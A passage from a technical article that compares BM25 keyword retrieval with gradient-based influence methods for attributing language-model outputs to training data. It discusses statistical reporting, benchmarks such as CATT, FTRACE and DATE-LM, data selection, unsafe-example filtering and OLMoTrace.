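where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Easy queries tend to be easy for both methods, and taking differences removes much of that shared variation.

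Suppose two methods are tested on the same 200 queries, each method's reciprocal ranks have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the correlation between the methods is 0.6. The standard error of the difference in MRR is 0.040 if one treats the two sets of results as unrelated and 0.025 if one pairs them by query. A difference of 0.06 is then 1.5 standard errors without pairing and 2.4 with it. If many queries come from the same template, they aren't fully independent, so resampling whole templates is safer than resampling single queries.

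Yu and colleagues trained three models for each version of CATT, so their error bars show how much results vary between training runs, not between sets of queries. BM25 ranks the documents the same way for every seed, but its average would still change with a different set of queries.

Storage and computing time belong in the report because they often determine the size of the experiment. Chang and colleagues needed 87 terabytes to store compressed gradients for C4. Anders and colleagues stopped at 100 prompts because the influence scores for their six models took about 18 days to compute.

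A complete report of a retrieval baseline would include:

- the software and its version, the exact BM25 formula, and the values of $k_1$ and $b$
- the query text, including whose answer it contains, and the treatment of punctuation, stopwords, word stems and aliases
- the size of the candidate pool, the way the experimenters chose it, the number of correct documents per query, the source of the word counts and the rule for ties
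- any filter, with the results of random order and BM25's order on the filtered pool
- the tuning each method received, and the queries used for it
- results for every control on the same pool, split by word overlap
- the average difference between methods on the same queries, with its standard error and the number of queries
- the computing time and storage for each method, including tuning

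## What a comparison with BM25 shows about an attribution claim

Even a well-built BM25 baseline settles only some of the questions people ask about attribution. Someone who says that a training document is "behind" a model's answer could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What BM25 adds |
|---|---|---|
| This document states what the model said | A reader, or an entailment model that readers have checked, judges that the text supports the output | A strong competitor. A method that finds fewer supporting documents than BM25 is a worse choice for this purpose |
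| This document changed what the model says | Retraining without the document, or a cheaper substitute such as one more training step on it | Another list of documents to remove or train on. A high BM25 score alone is no evidence of an effect |
| This ranking is specific to this model | The same method run on a second model with different training data, using the same query and documents | A fixed reference, since BM25 uses neither model |
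| This ranking is useful for a task | Results on the task, weighed against the cost | A very cheap method to beat |

Work on fact tracing often treats documents that state a fact and documents that cause a model's answer as the same. Park and colleagues define the task as finding the training examples that cause a model to generate a fact. Jiao and colleagues describe it as tracing facts in a model's output back to supporting evidence. Both used versions of FTRACE-TREX, whose labels mark only whether a document states the fact.

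### The model-swap argument

Suppose models A and B have the same design, but only A trained on a certain document. Removing the document from A's training data might change A's answer to a query, but it can't change B's. BM25 gives the document the same score for that query whichever model is being studied, so a high score can't establish that the document affected A's answer.

BM25's ranking is not evidence of causation, even when it finds the real cause. In CATT, the invented-facts benchmark of Yu and colleagues, BM25 found every relevant document in Rule Routings and in Function Bindings without distractors. But it would return the same list for the original Qwen model, which had never seen those documents. The evidence of causation comes from how Yu and colleagues built the training set.

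A near-perfect BM25 score also limits what a benchmark can show about other methods, because it means the benchmark can be solved without any information about the model. A gradient-based method with the same score might be using such information or might just be matching related texts. After the repairs, EK-FAC and BM25 both had a recall of 1.00 on Function Bindings, so EK-FAC's score doesn't show whether it used information about the model. Running EK-FAC on a second model that never trained on the documents would help distinguish the two possibilities.

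Researchers who study explanations of image classifiers use a similar test. A saliency map highlights the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes replacing the classifier's weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and checking whether the map changes. For the model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient-based explanation is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes whenever the weights do. A map that stays the same can't explain what the model learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that two methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed this test.

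BM25 would fail a test of whether rankings change when the model's weights are randomized, because it doesn't use the weights. Gradient-based attribution methods pass easily, since different weights give different gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* stresses that passing is necessary but not sufficient. A ranking can depend on the weights without containing any information about which documents the model learned from. For training data attribution, a second trained model is therefore a better comparison than a model with random weights.

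In such a test, the experimenter should use the same query text for both models. If the query includes each model's own answer, BM25 may return different documents for the two models, but only because the answers contain different words.

### What losing to BM25 doesn't show

If an attribution method is worse than BM25 at finding documents that support an answer, it is the wrong tool for that purpose. It may still find documents that influence the model. TrackStar, for example, found fewer supporting passages than BM25, but one training step on its passages raised the answer's probability more than one step on BM25's passages did.

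Jiao and colleagues found a similar split in their rerun of FTRACE, where they removed the top ten examples chosen by each method and retrained the models. The table shows how well BM25 and LESS found supporting examples, and what percentage of the facts the retrained models still got right. A lower percentage means the removed examples mattered more.

| Model | MRR, BM25 | MRR, LESS | Still correct without BM25's examples | Still correct without LESS's examples |
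|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.680 | 0.273 | 49.3 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.797 | 0.317 | 35.7 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.850 | 0.010 | 39.3 | 29.3 |

On the largest model, LESS rarely ranked a supporting example near the top, yet removing the examples it chose hurt performance more than removing BM25's. But the experiment has no control that removed random examples. Some of the drop would probably have occurred anyway, because the test used only facts that the original models answered correctly in all five runs. The results are decent evidence that LESS was at least as good as BM25 at finding examples that mattered, but they don't show how much of the drop was due to its choice of examples.

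Jiao and colleagues also retrained models for the task with swapped answers, after removing ten training examples per entity. Llama 3.1 8B gave the swapped answer to 1 percent of the queries when the removed examples were chosen by the gradient cosine, compared with 27 percent when they were chosen by BM25. The gradient cosine also beat BM25 on the two smaller models. But the plain dot product did worse than BM25 on both Llama models, so these results support particular gradient-based methods, not gradient-based methods in general.

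### Choosing training data

A ranking can be useful for a task even if it does not identify what influenced a model. DATE-LM tests this usefulness on two practical tasks, choosing training data and filtering out unsafe examples.

For pretraining, Jiao and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on web text and saved it after 10,000 and 30,000 steps. Each method scored a million passages by their relation to LAMBADA, a test where a model predicts the last word of a passage. The researchers added random noise to the scores to make the selection more varied, took the top 100,000 passages and trained the model on them for 200 more steps. The table gives the average percent accuracy on seven other tests and the total compute for selection and training.

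| Selection method | From step 10,000 | From step 30,000 | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1× |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1× |
| Representation similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3× |
| Gradient cosine | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11× |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13× |
| Classifier for educational value | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07× |

BM25 performed about as well as the gradient cosine with one-eleventh of the compute. Changing the seed shifts the average by up to 0.1, so the 0.07 gap at the earlier checkpoint could be due to the seed alone.

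MATES trains a small model to predict how much one training step on a passage would change the loss on LAMBADA. Jiao and colleagues tried an "oracle" version that measures this change directly, which takes far more computation. From step 30,000 it reached 50.36, only 0.10 above BM25 and still below the classifier, which only rates how educational a passage is. Better estimates of influence would therefore probably not have helped much here. The passages that most improve a model on LAMBADA may not be the best for the other seven tests.

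The experiment may understate the value of using the model to select data, because each method selected data only once and training then lasted 200 steps. Jiao and colleagues expect model-based methods to gain more in a longer training run, because these methods can select different data as the model changes and BM25 can't.

For fine-tuning, each method chose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples for Llama 3.1 8B, with the aim of improving its score on one test of general knowledge (MMLU), math (GSM8K) or reasoning (BBH):

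| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three runs | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6× |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

Neither gradient-based method beat the random average on any test. BM25 wasn't a good choice either, since it scored three points below random on BBH and barely above the best of the three random runs (60.1) on GSM8K.

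RDS+, which compares weighted averages of the model's hidden states across token positions, did best on MMLU and BBH. Jiao and colleagues group RDS+ and representation similarity with the simple baselines, but both methods use the model. The fine-tuning results therefore count against using gradients, but they don't support ignoring the model.

### Filtering out unsafe examples

Jiao and colleagues didn't run BM25 on the filtering task. They mixed fewer than 100 toxic, biased or otherwise unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary chat examples, then tested how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.01 for a random one.

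Wildguard, a language model trained to detect unsafe content, averaged 0.83 over three datasets. LESS, the best gradient-based method on average, scored between 0.63 and 0.70, depending on the model under study, and representation similarity scored between 0.67 and 0.99. The researchers then added examples where the assistant refuses a harmful request. Wildguard's score hardly changed, but LESS fell to between 0.37 and 0.52 and representation similarity to between 0.50 and 0.60. Both methods evidently misidentified many refusals as unsafe because refusals resemble unsafe examples.

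BM25 would have been particularly informative on one of the three datasets, JailbreakBench. With the two smaller models, all five gradient-based methods scored at least 0.999 on this dataset before the refusals were mixed in. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the data's highly structured format made these scores possible. If so, a search for the words of that format might have scored as well.

Jiao and colleagues got these near-perfect scores using the dataset's target answers as queries. When they used Pythia-1B's own unsafe responses instead, the scores on JailbreakBench fell to between 0.002 and 0.007, no better than chance. The methods could find examples that resembled the dataset's answers but couldn't trace what the model had written. Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the gradients of model-written text.

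LESS did better in a retraining test. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe, retrained the models and had GPT-4o rate their answers to unsafe prompts. These are the shares of answers with the worst rating, averaged over three models and three datasets:

| Training data | Worst-rated answers |
|---|---|
| All examples | 50% |
| Without Wildguard's top 30 | 49% |
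| Without representation similarity's top 30 | 47% |
| Without LESS's top 30 | 41% |
| No unsafe examples at all | 40% |

Wildguard was better at recognizing unsafe text, but removing the examples LESS chose made the models safer. This resembles the split between factual support and causal influence. The result is tentative because the reference sets contain only 10 to 30 prompts each, and the averages cover repeated answers from the same model, not repeated training runs. It is also a little suspicious that removing 30 examples worked almost as well as removing all 66 to 97.

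### Tracing free-form output

BM25 is already part of a working tool for tracing what a model writes. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that compares a response with the full training data of the OLMo models, about 3.2 billion documents. It works in these steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. These are the ones with the lowest product of token frequencies, which favors long stretches and rare words.
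3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, and merge any duplicates.
4. Rank the documents by BM25, with the prompt and the response together as the query.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average for a response of about 450 tokens. BM25 only ranks documents that already contain an exact match, so it never ranks a paraphrase that shares no distinctive wording with the response.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document had "a causal effect on the LM output", and that users shouldn't treat a match as evidence for the output or as a citation. They also say that text with overlapping words is likely to have influenced the output, but they call this a heuristic and don't test it.

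They did test relevance. GPT-4o rated the top documents 1.82 on average on a scale from 0 to 3 and judged 63 percent of them relevant. This supports a claim that the documents are useful. For example, if OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a web page with the same words and judge whether to trust it.

Exact matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks a match, leaving short fragments that many files contain. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 tokens, its MRR was 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method's.

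An influence method might pick quite different documents from BM25. Anders and colleagues compared BM25 and EK-FAC rankings for six language models, each with at most 1.7 billion parameters, using open-ended prompts such as "To open the locked door, you'll need".

For OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists overlapped by 11 percent on average. Two unrelated rankings of the 100,000 documents would share an average of $100 \times 100/100{,}000 = 0.1$ documents, or 0.1 percent. The overlap is about 110 times what we would expect by chance, although 89 of every 100 documents differ. Across prompts, it ranged from almost complete agreement to none.

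When Anders and colleagues replaced EK-FAC with a plain product of gradients, the overlap fell to 1 percent. They conclude that better estimates of influence agree more with BM25. One explanation is that documents with shared words really do have more influence. Another is that the curvature correction removes noise that had been hiding a tendency to match words. Their setup may encourage word matching, because they computed gradients for the prompt as well as the response. They didn't retrain any models, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

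The results were similar for all six models, but the training data for some, such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether those models trained on these documents. If the overlap is just as high for a model that never saw the documents, it can't be evidence of where the model learned its answer.

The agreement was also uneven. EK-FAC's top 1,000 contained 34 percent of BM25's top 100, while BM25's top 1,000 contained 28 percent of EK-FAC's top 100. Anders and colleagues also mixed each method's top 100 with 100 random documents and scored them with the other method. EK-FAC separated BM25's choices from the random documents fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). BM25 separated EK-FAC's choices less well, with an area of 0.63.

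Anders and colleagues take this as support for their two-step method of filtering with BM25 and then reordering by influence. But the filter works only to the extent that it keeps the documents the next step would rank highest, which is what the 0.63 measures. The 0.83 shows that EK-FAC also tends to give BM25's candidates high scores, but not that reordering them improves the list.

### Three readings of the evidence

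A skeptic can say that influence methods haven't yet justified the computation they require. The data selection results support this most clearly. For pretraining, selecting passages with the gradient cosine took about ten hours on eight graphics processors, while the training itself took an hour and a half. Anders and colleagues estimate that scoring a billion documents for 1,000 prompts would take about 20 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 processors. OLMoTrace searches three times as many documents in seconds on a machine with no graphics processors. The removal tests are harder for the skeptic to explain, because some gradient-based methods clearly beat BM25 on them.

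Defenders of influence methods reply that the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Park and colleagues made this argument about FTRACE-TREX, and Jiao and colleagues built their swapped-answer task to address the same problem. LESS's results on Llama 3.1 8B fit this view well, since it had an MRR of 0.010 but still found examples that mattered. CATT's results are harder to explain this way, because its labels mark the only documents that could have taught the model each fact, and most of the original gradient-based methods still failed to find them. Bad labels also can't explain why gradient-based selection did no better than random for fine-tuning, because that experiment measured the trained model's performance directly.

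Most of the results suggest that BM25 and influence methods measure different things. Chang and colleagues compared them on the same queries and passages. BM25 was better at finding passages that support a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that affect the model when it takes another training step on them. The filtering experiment shows a similar difference between recognizing unsafe text and finding the examples that make a model unsafe. This difference doesn't justify using influence methods that also fail to find influential documents, as the plain dot product often did.

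Combining the two kinds of method is less certain to work. Anders and colleagues leave a full test of their two-step method to future work. One such test would take BM25's top 1,000 documents, reorder them with EK-FAC, remove the new top 100 and retrain the model. If this changed the model's answers about as much as removing the top 100 from a full EK-FAC ranking, and more than removing BM25's own top 100, the combination would offer most of EK-FAC's benefit with a small fraction of the computation.
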